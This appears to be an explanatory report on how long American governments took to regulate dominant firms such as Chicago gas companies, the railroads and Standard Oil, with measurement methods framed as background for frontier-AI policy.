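# How long societies took to regulate dominant technology firms, why, and what that says about frontier AI

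## How is the delay before regulation measured?

Regulation of dominant firms is the use of law to control what a company may charge, whom it must serve or how it may organise itself, once its customers have few alternatives. In the United States it developed mainly from the 1870s onward, first for railroads and later for gas, electricity and telephones. Companies in each of these industries were dominant for some time before any rule bound them. The length of that delay has become a practical question since 2022, as governments decide how to treat frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Comparing AI with the railroads requires measuring the delay for each, and the result depends heavily on when the count starts and stops.

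The measured delay before regulation depends on which events mark its start and end. Troesken (1994), in *The Institutional Antecedents of State Utility Regulation*, reconstructed the history of gas lighting in Chicago. Companies sold gas there from about 1850, and Illinois created a state commission to control their rates in 1913, about 63 years later. But the mergers that produced a lasting monopoly began only in 1897, and the city council ordered a price cut in 1900, which makes the delay three years. Both figures are correct, but neither is much use unless it is reported with its start and end events.

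### Four kinds of industry

A general-purpose technology is one that spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions in the industries that adopt it. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) introduced the term and gave the steam engine and the electric motor as likely examples.

A network industry provides its service over connected infrastructure, or provides a service that becomes more valuable as more people join. In *Antitrust and Regulation*, Carlton and Picker (2014) call the railroads the first great network industry. They point out that a decision about one part of a network affects the rest. For example, trains cannot run between two neighbouring jurisdictions if one regulator requires a track gauge of 5 feet and the other requires 4 feet 6 inches.

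A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, gives the formal condition. If C(q) is the cost of producing a quantity q, and total demand is Q, then one firm is the cheapest arrangement when

C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₖ)

for any way of dividing Q among k firms. Gas mains are a good example. Suppose the pipes for a town cost 100 and each unit of gas costs 1 to make. One company can supply 100 units for 200; two companies, each with its own pipes, would spend 300 between them.

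One firm can stop being the cheapest way to supply a market when demand grows or technology changes. Joskow gives the example of a firm whose total cost is 1 + q², so its cost per unit is lowest at an output of 1. Two such firms sharing the market equally would spend 2 + Q²/2, where Q is their combined output. A single firm would spend 1 + Q², which is less only while Q is below the square root of 2, about 1.41. If demand grows past that point, two firms are cheaper. New technology can have the same effect by reducing the fixed cost. Water gas, a process that needed a smaller plant, arrived in Chicago around 1880. Six new companies formed between 1881 and 1885, and their entry and the cheaper process together cut real gas prices by about half.

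A common carrier is a firm with a legal duty to serve anyone on reasonable terms. Railroads are the standard example, but the duty is much older. Joskow traces it to medieval craft guilds, which had to serve anyone at reasonable prices in return for their monopolies, and to the "common callings" of English law, such as innkeeping.

These categories overlap, but one can apply without the others. Electricity is a general-purpose technology and the wires under a street are a natural monopoly, yet many rival manufacturers can make the motors that run on the current. A technology can therefore transform an economy without giving any single company power over its customers, so the delay has to be measured from when a company becomes dominant, however important the invention was.

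### The tools of control

Rate regulation is control by a public body of the prices a firm may charge. Joskow describes several ways American governments have done this. A legislature can write maximum prices into a statute, as Illinois did for Chicago's grain warehouses in a law that the Supreme Court upheld in 1877, but it must then amend the statute whenever costs change. A city can set prices in a franchise, the contract that lets a company use public streets, but it then has little power to change the terms without the company's consent. Independent commissions, with their own engineers and accountants, eventually prevailed. The company files a list of prices, must serve every eligible customer at those prices, and needs the commission's approval to change them. The commission tries to allow enough profit to keep the company investing, but no more. OpenStax's *Regulating Natural Monopolies*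 uses the term cost-plus regulation for setting prices by adding a permitted return to the company's costs. Under a price cap, the commission sets a maximum price for some years ahead, and the company keeps whatever it saves by cutting costs.

Antitrust is law against monopolisation and against agreements that restrain competition. In the United States it rests mainly on the Sherman Act of 1890, which prosecutors and private parties enforce case by case in court. A court can forbid a cartel, break up a company, or approve a consent decree, which is a settlement that binds the company without a full judgment against it. Joskow notes that American law does not forbid merely having monopoly power, so antitrust offers no remedy for high prices when the monopoly grew out of the technology itself. Carlton and Picker add that judges are good at prohibiting conduct but bad at prescribing it. Setting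 a price, or the terms on which a rival may use a network, takes detailed knowledge of the industry, and judges are generalists who can rule only on the disputes that litigants bring. Commissions, they argue, have the opposite weakness, because they find it hard to refuse the industries they oversee.

Under licensing, a company needs official permission to operate, and the authority can attach terms to that permission. Chicago used its control of the streets this way in 1891, when it agreed with the main gas company that the price to ordinary customers would stay at $1.25 per thousand cubic feet until 1893 and then fall by five cents a year until it reached $1. The city would also take 3.5 percent of the company's receipts. In return, it promised to protect the company from competitors, but it broke that promise within four years by admitting two. Licensing is an ambiguous tool because an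 authority that can impose conditions on a company can also shield it from rivals.

Under public ownership, the government replaces the private firm with an enterprise it owns, appoints the managers and sets the prices. The United States has used public ownership sparingly, mostly for water and for roughly a fifth of electricity. Many countries in Europe, Latin America and Asia ran their telephone and energy networks this way until the late twentieth century.

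### Four dates and three delays

Four dates are enough to describe most cases. The last column of the table gives the years for an invented industry.

| Date | What it marks | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance date | The year a firm or group of firms came to control most of a market, or the only service most customers could get | 1940 |
| Awareness date | The year organised public demand for control appeared, in petitions, party platforms, official inquiries or polls | 1944 |
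| First law | The first statute aimed at the problem, whether or not it worked | 1948 |
| Effective date | The year a binding rule or order first changed dominant firms' prices, structure or conduct and was not soon overturned | 1955 |

Three delays separate these dates. The recognition delay runs from dominance to awareness, which here took four years. The legislative delay runs from awareness to the first law, another four years. The enforcement delay runs from the first law to the effective date, seven years. The total delay is fifteen years.

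Suppose that this industry's main device was invented in 1900, and that dozens of small makers sold it for forty years before one of them bought up the rest. Counting from the invention gives a delay of 55 years, but for forty of those years there was no dominant firm to regulate. Counting this way also distorts comparisons between industries. Suppose a second industry has the same four dates, but its device was invented in 1930. Its government would seem to have acted more than twice as fast, in 25 years instead of 55, although both governments acted at the same speed and the second market simply took less time to consolidate.

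Popular comparisons often contain this flaw. A familiar example is the 58 years between Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent in 1876 and the creation of the Federal Communications Commission in 1934. This example also ends the count too late, since 39 states already had agencies with authority over telephones by 1913.

The total delay is divided into parts because a long wait can have different causes. Perhaps nobody noticed the problem, or everybody noticed but the legislature was deadlocked, or the law passed and the courts gutted it. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, makes a similar division for AI-driven robots, separating the time effects take to become visible from the time institutions then take to respond. Liu also warns that the stages need not follow in order. The same is true of the four dates. Public demand can come before dominance, which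 makes the recognition delay negative. A general law such as the Sherman Act may predate a new company, in which case the total delay is a better basis for comparison than its parts.

Deciding when a firm became dominant takes judgement. In Chicago, two gas companies divided the city between them as early as 1862, and a holding company called the Gas Trust briefly controlled almost the whole market in 1887, but new competitors undid both arrangements. The delay is best measured from 1897, when the Illinois legislature made it nearly impossible for new companies to enter and most of the existing ones merged, because that was the monopoly regulators eventually confronted. When competition has ended one period of dominance, the delay is measured from the start of the next.

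### When a rule counts as effective

The effective date is the hardest of the four to determine, because a law can exist for years without binding anyone. In 1900 the Chicago council ordered the gas companies to cut their price from $1.00 to 75 cents. The main company refused and the dispute went to court, where a federal judge held in 1904 that the city could not set gas prices unless the state legislature gave it that power. Troesken's comparison of the ordered price with the actual price shows that customers still paid $1.00 from 1900 to 1905.

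National law has produced the same result. In 1897, the Supreme Court ruled that the commission enforcing the Interstate Commerce Act, the 1887 railroad law, could reject a rate but not set one. Winning in court can also change little. Carlton and Picker quote the commission's report for 1901, in which it wrote that two Supreme Court rulings against joint rate-setting by railroads had "produced no practical effect upon the railway operations of the country".

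Statistical studies of electricity regulation disagree about its effects. In 1962 the economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared electricity prices in American states with and without regulation in the early 1920s and found a difference of under 5 percent, which persuaded many economists that regulation did very little. Sam Peltzman (Chicago Booth Review, 1993) explained that a miscoded variable and the wrong type of logarithm had shrunk the estimate. The corrected estimate, from the same data, was that regulation lowered prices by about a quarter, although the statistical evidence for any effect remained weak. But *Capture or contract?* (2012) found that investment in generating capacity between 1902 and 1937 slowed under state regulation. Lyon and Wilson, who wrote it, read this as a sign that the companies had captured their regulators and were keeping prices up.

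We cannot date regulation from when it produced a net benefit to customers if specialists with decades of data disagree on the direction of the effect. Lyon and Wilson instead follow a convention used by several earlier economists and treat regulation as effective three years after the law that created a state's commission. They also tried other intervals, which changed the size of the estimated effect but not their conclusions, and three years fitted the data best. A fixed interval is reasonable for dozens of similar commissions set up within a few years of each other, but it would be badly misleading for a single commission that spent a decade or more without the powers it needed.

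The definition in the table therefore requires evidence of three things in each case: a rule or order legally bound the firm, the firm changed its prices, structure or conduct because of it, and the change lasted. An order that a court suspends within months does not qualify. The rule must have caused the change because prices can also change without regulation. Chicago gas fell from $2.38 in 1878 to $1.00 in 1897 with no rate regulation. The definition does not require the change to benefit customers, so a rule that served the industry can still qualify.

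This standard is stricter than Liu's, under which a lag ends when the authorities change an enforceable obligation, open a formal regulatory or competition review, or deliver support to the people affected. Liu does not count public statements or preliminary consultations. That works well for measuring how soon institutions begin to act. But a company under review can charge the same prices as before, sometimes for many years, so the opening of an inquiry belongs with the awareness date. Likewise, an antitrust suit counts from the year its remedy takes effect, not the year the government filed it, and a company's voluntary promise does not count at all.

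Chicago is an awkward case for this standard because the city bargained with the gas company instead of imposing a price. In 1905 the legislature gave the city power over gas rates. In 1906 the council and the company agreed on 85 cents for five years, and the price fell. Troesken suspects that the city bargained because it feared another defeat in court. Still, the contract bound the company, which signed it when the city could threaten something worse, so 1906 is the effective date. The company became dominant in 1897, a mass rally opposed the gas monopoly that spring, and the first ordinance followed in 1900. The recognition delay was therefore zero, the legislative delay three years and the enforcement delay six.

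### Cases that have not finished

Some industries have no effective date yet. Statisticians call these cases right-censored because regulation had not taken effect when observation stopped. The delay is longer than the time elapsed so far, but its full length is unknown. A case is also censored if competition destroys the dominant firm before regulators act.

Leaving out industries that still lack effective regulation makes governments look faster than they are, because the slowest cases are the most likely to be missing. Suppose that, of five industries, three came under effective regulation after 10, 12 and 20 years, and two still lack it after 25 and 6 years. The average delay for the three regulated industries is 14 years, but this excludes the industry that has already gone 25 years without effective regulation.

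The hazard rate avoids the difficulty. It is the chance that regulation arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. The simplest estimate divides the number of arrivals by the total years of waiting, including waits that have not ended. This gives 3 arrivals in 73 years of waiting, or about 4 percent a year. If the rate never changed, the average wait would be about 24 years, and an industry that became dominant today would have roughly a one in three chance of effective regulation within ten years.

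The weak point is the assumption of a steady rate. By Lyon and Wilson's dates, Massachusetts set up state regulation of electricity in 1887 and no other state did so until 1905. Then 22 states acted between 1911 and 1915, or about one in seven of the remaining states each year. An average across the whole period would be too high for the years before 1905 and too low for 1911 to 1915. Knittel (2006), in *The Adoption of State Electricity Regulation*, dealt with this by letting the hazard rate vary with conditions in each state. States adopted regulation sooner where generating capacity was short, where incomes were higher, where fewer homes had electricity, and where industry and coal mining were strong.

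## How long did the American railroads escape effective regulation?

The American railroads escaped effective federal control for about 36 years. By around 1870 they were the only practical way for most inland farmers to send grain to market, but Congress did not give a commission power over rates that the courts upheld until 1906. Some states moved much faster. Illinois wrote railroad regulation into its constitution in 1870, and Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin passed rate laws within four years. Federal control was delayed mainly because Congress argued over a remedy until 1887 and the Supreme Court then took away most of the new law's force, not because the problem went unnoticed.

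### Why a short haul could cost more than a long one

Several railroads ran between the big midwestern cities and the Atlantic ports, and boats on the Great Lakes and the Mississippi offered another route when the water was open. This competition kept rates low. Most farming towns had only one railroad and no navigable water. According to *The Origins of State Railroad Regulation* (Kanazawa and Noll, 1994), most rural shippers paid more for a short haul than others paid for a long haul on a competitive route.

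Invented figures show how this could happen. A railroad runs 900 miles from a western city to a seaport and passes through a farming town 600 miles from the port. Moving a hundred pounds of wheat to the port costs the railroad 15 cents from the city and 10 cents from the town. In the city, competition from other railroads keeps the rate at 18 cents. Farmers near the town can avoid the railroad only by carting their wheat to a distant river and shipping it by boat, which costs them 35 cents. The railroad can therefore charge them 34 cents, almost twice the city rate for two-thirds of the distance.

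The railroad still wants the city traffic because every hundred pounds brings in 3 cents towards the track and bridges, which the railroad must pay for anyway. But most of its profit comes from the town.

The remedy that farmers demanded was a short-haul clause, a rule against charging more for a shorter haul than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction. Its effect depends on what the rival railroads do:

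| Situation | City rate | Town rate | Hundredweight carried from city and town | Earnings above running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 18 cents | 34 cents | 1,000 and 400 | $126 |
| Rule, and rivals keep the city rate low | 18 cents | 18 cents | 1,000 and 500 | $70 |
| Rule, and rivals let the city rate rise | 26 cents | 26 cents | 900 and 450 | $171 |

Rivals may well let the city rate rise, because they also serve small towns and face the same rule. The town then pays 8 cents less, the city pays 8 cents more, and the railroad earns more than before. Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast proved the general result in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (1987). A short-haul clause always lowers short-haul rates, and it raises long-haul rates unless competition is so fierce that no railroad expects its own shipments to affect the price. Railroad profits can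 rise or fall, so a railroad might have had reason to welcome the rule.

### The states act first

Early railroad charters often set maximum rates, but these stopped mattering as the cost of running trains fell during the 1860s. Shippers could also sue over unjustified price differences, usually in their own county courthouse. From 1863 on, Congress and the Supreme Court moved most of these suits to federal courts, which were farther away and less likely to have a jury friendly to shippers.

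Legislatures that wanted to impose new limits faced a constitutional obstacle. The Supreme Court had held in the Dartmouth College case of 1819 that a corporate charter was a contract, which a state could not change unless it had reserved the right to do so. Illinois legislators introduced railroad bills throughout the 1860s, but only a weak one became law, in 1869. The governor vetoed a stronger bill that year on constitutional grounds.

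The new Illinois constitution of 1870 was meant to end this stalemate. It declared the railroads public highways, ordered the legislature to set reasonable maximum rates and to forbid unjust discrimination, and banned mergers between parallel lines. Citizens voted on the railroad article separately, and at least two-thirds of voters in every county supported it.

Kanazawa and Noll used the county returns to infer what voters expected regulation to do. If voters expected it to prop up a railroad cartel, every county should have opposed it. If they expected fair prices, support should have been strongest where one railroad had a monopoly and weakest where several competed. If they expected rates so low they amounted to confiscation, counties with railroads should have supported regulation, and counties still waiting for one should have opposed it because nobody would build there.

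The two economists related the vote in 101 counties (all but Cook County, which contains Chicago) to railroad access, the number of competing lines, farm output, coal mining, river ports and party loyalty. They estimated that support would be 78 percent in an otherwise average county with no railroad and 90 percent in one with the densest network. A port on the Mississippi lowered estimated support from 84 percent to about 76. Support was especially strong in farm counties with large grain harvests.

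These results rule out the idea that voters expected a cartel. Choosing between the other two explanations is harder. Kanazawa and Noll favour the fair-price explanation, because even counties without railroads voted heavily for the article. But counties with several railroads supported it more strongly than that explanation allows, so they have to suppose that farmers there voted out of sympathy for farmers elsewhere.

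The delegates who wrote the constitution were less enthusiastic about regulation than the voters were. About a quarter of them voted to remove the instruction to set maximum rates. In a district with no railroad, a Democratic delegate had an estimated 9 percent chance of supporting the instruction and a Republican had a 21 percent chance, although voters in such places backed the article by large majorities. Kanazawa and Noll conclude that the railroads had much more influence over elected representatives than over the public. This influence would also help to explain why bills kept failing in the legislature during the 1860s.

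The best-known state laws came from the Grange, a farmers' society that began as a social and educational club and turned to politics in the late 1860s. In 1873 and 1874, Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin passed the Granger laws, which typically capped fares and freight rates, limited price discrimination and regulated grain warehouses.

Only the Illinois law lasted. In 1874 Minnesota gave a board of commissioners the power to set maximum rates, but a year later it replaced the board with a single commissioner who could do little more than inspect the railroads' books. Wisconsin repealed its law, one of the strictest, after two years. The Grange was shrinking at the same time. In Iowa, the number of local granges per 100,000 farm people fell from 806 in September 1874 to 382 in July 1876.

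The railroads had warned that regulation would stop investors from building new lines. Kanazawa and Noll checked this against figures that Charles Detrick published in 1903. From 1871 to 1873, before most of the laws took effect, track mileage grew by 44.5 percent in the four Granger states and by 45.4 percent in four similar states nearby. In 1874 and 1875, with the laws in force, it grew by 6 percent in the Granger states and 4.1 percent in the others. Minnesota was the exception, where growth fell from 79 percent in 1871–73 to 2.1 percent in the year of its strict law and recovered after repeal.

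The figures show no sign that regulation caused a general collapse, but they are not a strong test. Construction had slumped across the country after the financial panic of 1873, the laws were new, and many towns were hurrying to get lines built before their subsidy offers expired.

The railroads also went to court. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court upheld the state's control of grain warehouses, many of which had refused to obey the law. It reasoned that the public had an interest in how owners used such property. The railroad cases decided at the same time mattered more, because they allowed states to regulate a railroad unless its charter specifically exempted it. According to *The Granger Laws*, a short online history, the companies had also argued that only the federal government could regulate trade between states. The Court rejected that argument in 1877 but accepted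 it in 1886.

Some states used short-haul clauses instead of maximum rates. The Harvard economist Ripley (1912), in *Railroads*, counted about seventeen states that had adopted the principle before 1887, starting with Vermont in 1850. Massachusetts enforced its clause so strictly that Provincetown, 120 miles from Boston by land but only 36 by sea, could not have a lower rate than the places along the way. Ripley is inconsistent about how well these laws worked, writing in one passage that states had used them "to little effect" and in another that railroads usually obeyed them.

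### From Wabash to the Interstate Commerce Act

On 25 October 1886, in *Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not regulate the price of any part of a shipment that crossed its borders. Most Midwestern grain was bound for other states or Europe, so the ruling left the states unable to deal with the short-haul problem by themselves. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act within about three months.

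Bills had been before Congress for more than a decade. The House first passed one in 1874, by 121 votes to 116. From the late 1870s its main advocate was John Reagan of Texas, who wanted a strict short-haul clause and a ban on pooling, the practice by which rival railroads shared out traffic or revenue. He wanted the courts to enforce both. The Senate preferred a bill from Shelby Cullom of Illinois, which would set up a commission and let it supervise pools. By the end of July 1886 the House had passed its own bill by 192 to 41 and the Senate had passed its own by 47 to 4, but they could not agree on a single text.

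The final Act combined the two. It created the five-member Interstate Commerce Commission, as the Senate wanted, and included the House's ban on pooling and a short-haul clause that applied only "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions". The Act also required reasonable rates, made railroads publish them, and outlawed rebates, the secret discounts railroads gave to favoured shippers such as Standard Oil.

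The timing suggests that Wabash broke the deadlock, and Gilligan and colleagues think it did. They point to the *New York Times*, which two days after the ruling called it a powerful argument for a national law, and by 10 December reported little doubt that the bill would pass.

The same three economists studied how the House voted. *Regulation and the Theory of Legislative Choice* (1989) explains the Act as a bargain between railroads and short-haul shippers, both of which had to be satisfied because their strength differed between the two chambers. They analysed the July 1886 choice between Reagan's bill and Cullom's, which Reagan's won by 134 to 104, and the January 1887 vote on the final Act. They tried to predict each member's vote from local economic conditions, such as the amount of railroad capital, the return it earned, the value of farmland and whether the district lay west of Chicago.

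Poole and Rosenthal (1993), in *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, tested a different explanation. They used each member's entire voting record, about 900 votes for someone who served three terms, to place him on two scales. One ran roughly from southern Democrats to New England Republicans and the other from cities to farm districts. They then compared how well the two methods predicted the votes that the earlier study had used:

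| Method of prediction | Reagan's bill against Cullom's | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that everyone joined the majority | 56% | 83% |
| Local economic conditions | 81% | 82% |
| Voting record | 92% | 84% |
| Both together | 96% | 84% |

Voting records predicted the close vote much better than economic data did. Neither helped much in predicting the vote on the final Act, which most members supported. The southern vote accounts for much of the difference, since members from the former Confederacy backed Reagan's bill by 57 to 4, even though the debates barely mentioned southern railroads. Poole and Rosenthal suggest that northern investors' growing control of southern railroads gave the South a reason to want lower rates at the investors' expense. But predicting votes from other votes shows who sided with whom without explaining why. The earlier study was also at a disadvantage because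 its economic data covered whole states instead of districts.

Their analysis of roll calls from 1878 onwards bears more directly on the delay. In 1878, members' voting records correctly predicted only about two-thirds of their votes on railroad regulation, compared with 54 to 58 percent from assuming that everyone voted with the majority. By December 1884, voting records predicted about nine in ten members' votes on most roll calls. Members had no settled position on the railroads at first, and the issue took roughly six years to line up with the other divisions in Congress. Courts played little part in the delay during those years.

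Poole and Rosenthal also dispute that Wabash was decisive. They argue from the debates that some kind of law was coming anyway, and that the two votes in the earlier study cannot settle the matter because both the bill and the legal background changed between July 1886 and January 1887. The lopsided votes of July 1886 support their view. Wabash probably hastened the compromise by making continued deadlock harder to defend, but an Act would very likely have passed without it.

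### Did the railroads want regulation?

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that the railroads wanted federal regulation. Their private cartels kept collapsing into price wars, and on this view a federal agency could hold rates up where the cartels had failed. Some evidence supports this. Long-haul rates rose after 1887, and the Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, which is sympathetic to Kolko's view, names two early converts to regulation at the New York Central, its head William Vanderbilt and its lawyer Chauncey Depew.

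To find out what investors expected, Gilligan and colleagues collected monthly share returns from 1884 to 1888 for coal companies, which were major short-haul shippers, and for five groups of railroads. After allowing for movements in the stock market and the economy, they measured unusual gains in October and November 1886, around the Wabash ruling, and in April and May 1887, when the new commission was starting work.

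Around the Wabash decision, coal shares gained 9.1 percent and southern railroad shares gained 10 percent. Shares in the eastern railroads, including the New York Central, gained 3.3 percent in the first period and 7.7 percent in the second. Investors seem to have expected both shippers and some railroads to profit, as in the last row of the invented example.

Railroad shares rose less in states where farmers were powerful, as measured by the value of farmland. This is evidence against the possibility that shares rose simply because Wabash freed the companies from state control, since railroads in those states should then have gained most. However, the comparison covers only five groups of railroads. The findings for the second period are also less certain than those for the first. In the 1990 version of the study by Gilligan and colleagues, the commission's early rulings reduced some of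 the railroads' gains.

The share prices do not support Kolko's explanation of why railroads might have benefited. If the Act worked by rescuing failing cartels, the railroads with the least stable cartels should have gained most. They gained slightly less than the others, though the difference could be due to chance. The larger gains went to railroads with high returns on capital, which Gilligan and colleagues take as a sign of local monopolies.

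The actions of the railroads and their allies also count against Kolko. The companies fought the Granger laws and got them repealed or gutted in three of the four states. The federal Act banned pooling, which a cartel would have wanted to protect. Poole and Rosenthal found that members from states where railroads earned high returns were less likely to vote for the final Act. The evidence is consistent with a narrower claim, that some large railroads preferred a mild federal commission to Reagan's bill and a few expected to do well under it.

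### How the courts emptied the Act

The railroads cooperated at first. Ripley describes nearly three years of growing compliance with the short-haul clause. Railroads between Chicago and the East cut their local rates to satisfy it. Even in the South, where opposition was strongest, one company revised its rates as far as Atlanta.

Resistance began in 1890, when the commission tried to prosecute secret rebates. A grain shipper named Counselman refused to testify, citing the constitutional protection against self-incrimination, and the Supreme Court sided with him in 1892. Congress responded by giving witnesses full immunity. Another witness challenged that law. The Court upheld it in 1896, six years after the resistance began, which established that witnesses had to answer the commission's questions.

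The commission could not enforce its own orders either. If a railroad refused to obey, the commission had to ask a federal court to enforce the order, and the court could hear new evidence. Railroads learned to hold back their evidence until then, so the judges were in effect deciding a different case.

Two Supreme Court decisions in 1897 did the most damage. The first was *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway Company*, decided on 24 May and usually called the Maximum Rate case. For ten years the commission had assumed that when it rejected an unreasonable rate, it could set a lower one. The Court held that it could not, because Congress would have granted so large a power plainly if it had meant to. That left the commission only the power to reject rates, which was of little practical use. If the commission struck down the town's 34-cent rate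 in the earlier example, the railroad could charge 33 cents and the farmers would have to start a new case.

The second was the Alabama Midland case, later that year, which depended on the words "substantially similar circumstances and conditions". The Court ruled that competition, for example from boats, could make the circumstances of a long haul different from those of a short one. But competition was the usual reason long hauls were cheap, so the exception covered most of the cases the clause was supposed to prevent. The Court also confirmed that judges could re-examine the commission's findings of fact. Gordon (1986), in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway*, quotes Justice Harlan, who complained in dissent that the commission had lost the "authority to do anything of an effective character".

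Histories often say that the railroads won 15 of the 16 commission cases that reached the Supreme Court in this period, but accounts differ on how to arrive at that figure. Gordon writes that the commission won a single appeal between 1897 and 1906. Landry and Stone, in *The Trans-Missouri Case*, place the single victory in the decade after 1887 and identify it as *United States v. Trans-Missouri Freight Association*. But that was an antitrust suit brought by the federal government under the Sherman Act, not a test of a commission order. The 1896 ruling on witnesses was also a victory for enforcement, and it falls outside Gordon's dates. The commission nearly always lost, but the exact count is unreliable because it depends on which years and kinds of case are included.

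### How Congress restored the commission's powers

Congress took nine years to answer the rulings of 1897. The Elkins Act of 1903 strengthened the ban on rebates but left the commission without power to set rates. The Hepburn Act, which became law on 29 June 1906, let the commission set a maximum rate once a hearing had found the existing one unreasonable. Constitutional Law Reporter, a legal website, notes that the commission's decisions now had the force of law without a court having to enforce them first. Railroads could still appeal. The Act did not define a reasonable rate, as Gordon's entry on it points out, so the courts continued to apply their 1898 rule that a regulated company must be able to earn a fair return.

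The short-haul clause was not restored until the Mann-Elkins Act of 1910, which removed the words about similar circumstances that the Court had relied on in the Alabama Midland case. The same Act let the commission suspend a rate increase while it investigated, and extended its authority to telephone companies. According to a 1935 history that Gilligan and colleagues cite, the clause provided effective control from 1887 to 1897 and very little from then until 1910, after which it revived.

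### Which dates to use

| Date | Illinois | Federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | By 1870 | About 1870 |
| Awareness | 1860s | By 1870 |
| First law | 1869 | 1887 |
| Effective | 1873 to 1877 | 1906 |

The dominance date is approximate, because a railroad had a local monopoly in many towns as soon as it arrived. By 1870, though, rivers had become a minor route for midwestern grain. St. Louis received about 6 million bushels by riverboat from the upper Mississippi and Illinois rivers in 1871, while Chicago handled about 72 million in all. Awareness came no later than dominance and probably earlier, since Iowa called a constitutional convention in 1857 partly to deal with railroad charters and subsidies.

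In Illinois the delay was three years if regulation began with the 1873 law, or seven if it began with the court victory of 1877. Both dates are based on when the law became binding. Kanazawa and Noll do not measure how far rates fell, and they call for more research on this.

The federal effective date is more open to dispute, but 1906 is the better date for control of rates in general, and 1910 for the short-haul clause. Railroads did cut local rates in 1887, and counting those cuts as effective regulation would put the federal delay at 17 years. But the change did not last. Full cooperation ended after about three years, lower courts began to narrow the short-haul clause in 1891, and the Supreme Court disabled it in 1897.

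With 1906 as the end point, the recognition delay was zero, the legislative delay was 17 years and the enforcement delay was 19 years, so more than half of the wait came after Congress had passed a law.

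## Why did Standard Oil last until 1911?

Standard Oil refined petroleum into kerosene, which Americans burned in their lamps. Refining was not a natural monopoly, since a refinery far smaller than Standard could reach the lowest costs (Lamoreaux 2019, *The Problem of Bigness*). This report includes Standard because it is the model antitrust case and because it gained its power through two networks, the railroads that carried oil to market and the pipelines that collected it from the wells.

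Standard controlled about nine-tenths of American refining by 1879, and the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911, 32 years later. The law the Court applied had been in force for 21 of those years. Federal officials seldom used it against large companies until 1902, and the suit against Standard took five years.

### From 4 percent to 90 percent

Standard's share of the industry rose from about 4 percent to about 90 percent during the 1870s. Its opportunity came from the railroads, which kept undercutting one another for the oil trade. In 1871 three railroads planned to end this competition with the help of a few leading refiners, including Standard's president, John D. Rockefeller. The refiners would form the South Improvement Company and divide their shipments among the railroads in agreed proportions. In return they would receive rebates on their own oil and "drawbacks", payments for every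 barrel their competitors shipped.

*Lords of Industry* (1910), a collection of articles by the journalist Henry Demarest Lloyd, gives the terms of one contract. The railroad would double its charges to everyone, then pay Standard Oil a dollar for each barrel it shipped and a dollar for each barrel its competitors shipped. Suppose the doubled charge was $2 a barrel and Standard Oil and its competitors each shipped 100 barrels. Standard Oil would pay $200 and get back $100 for its own oil and $100 for its competitors' oil, so it would ship free while they paid $2 a barrel.

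Oil producers in Pennsylvania refused to ship their oil, which stopped the plan before it took effect. But for several months other refiners expected to face these terms, and Rockefeller used the time to buy almost all his competitors in Cleveland. Lamoreaux, following the economists Elizabeth Granitz and Benjamin Klein, points out that firms outside a cartel normally gain by undercutting it. Only the threat of much higher freight costs explains why so many refiners sold at prices they thought too low.

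The rebates soon returned in private agreements. Langlois (2016) reports in *Antitrust* that Rockefeller obtained special rates from the New York Central within two weeks of the plan's collapse, from the Erie by 1874 and from the Pennsylvania Railroad in 1877. According to sworn testimony that Lloyd collected, the public rate for carrying a barrel of refined oil to New York was $1.90, and Standard paid $1.10 to $1.20 less. Standard also came to own the pipelines in the oil fields. One firm with full tanks let thousands of barrels run into the ground because it could not get the pipeline to carry its oil. After that it sold everything to Standard at 22 to 25 cents a barrel below the market price.

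American Heritage's *1870s Standard Oil* dates Standard's reaching 90 percent to 1878, and *Supreme Court Orders Standard Oil Breakup* (Pusey, 2026) dates it to 1879. The later year is the safer date for its dominance.

### What the public knew, and what it objected to

People in the oil trade objected from the start. They held nightly protest meetings in 1872, and in August 1878 they petitioned the governor of Pennsylvania. A grand jury there indicted Rockefeller for criminal conspiracy, but a later governor refused to request his extradition and the state's supreme court halted the most important of the other cases. The producers settled in February 1880. The settlement still allowed railroads to give rebates to large shippers, and according to Lloyd, Standard Oil was the only large shipper.

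The rebates became a wider public issue in 1879, when a New York committee investigating the railroads took evidence on them. By Lloyd's count, the head of the New York Central answered 116 of 249 questions by saying he did not know or could not remember. Lloyd's article "The Story of a Great Monopoly" appeared in the *Atlantic Monthly* in March 1881. *The Journalist as Reformer*, a biography of Lloyd, records that the magazine sold out seven editions and that newspapers reprinted the piece. The awareness date is therefore 1879, or 1881 at the latest. Ida Tarbell's better-known series on Standard in *McClure's Magazine* did not begin until 1902.

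Historians disagree about why Americans objected to Standard Oil. Kerosene fell from about 25 cents a gallon to less than 10 during the 1870s, much faster than prices in general. Lamoreaux concludes that Americans worried less about high prices than about Standard shutting other people out of the trade and using its wealth to control politics. Standard gave them some reason to fear its political influence when it contributed $250,000 to the fund that the Republican organiser Marcus Hanna raised to defeat William Jennings Bryan, the Democratic candidate for president in 1896.

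An essay published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argues that the case against Standard came largely from its competitors. Tarbell's father had made wooden oil barrels until Standard's railroad tank cars ruined his business, and her brother was treasurer of a rival oil company. The essay also argues that the rebates were ordinary business, because railroads had high fixed costs and gave discounts to many customers who could fill whole trains, and because Standard supplied its own tank cars.

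This is a reasonable explanation of discounts, but it does not explain drawbacks, because another company's shipment does not reduce a railroad's cost of carrying Standard's oil. Rebates explain how Standard became dominant better than efficiency does. The efficiency argument is stronger for the years that followed, and may help to explain how Standard kept its position. Langlois reports that Standard reduced its 53 refineries to 21 in the three years after 1882 and cut the average cost of refining by two-thirds.

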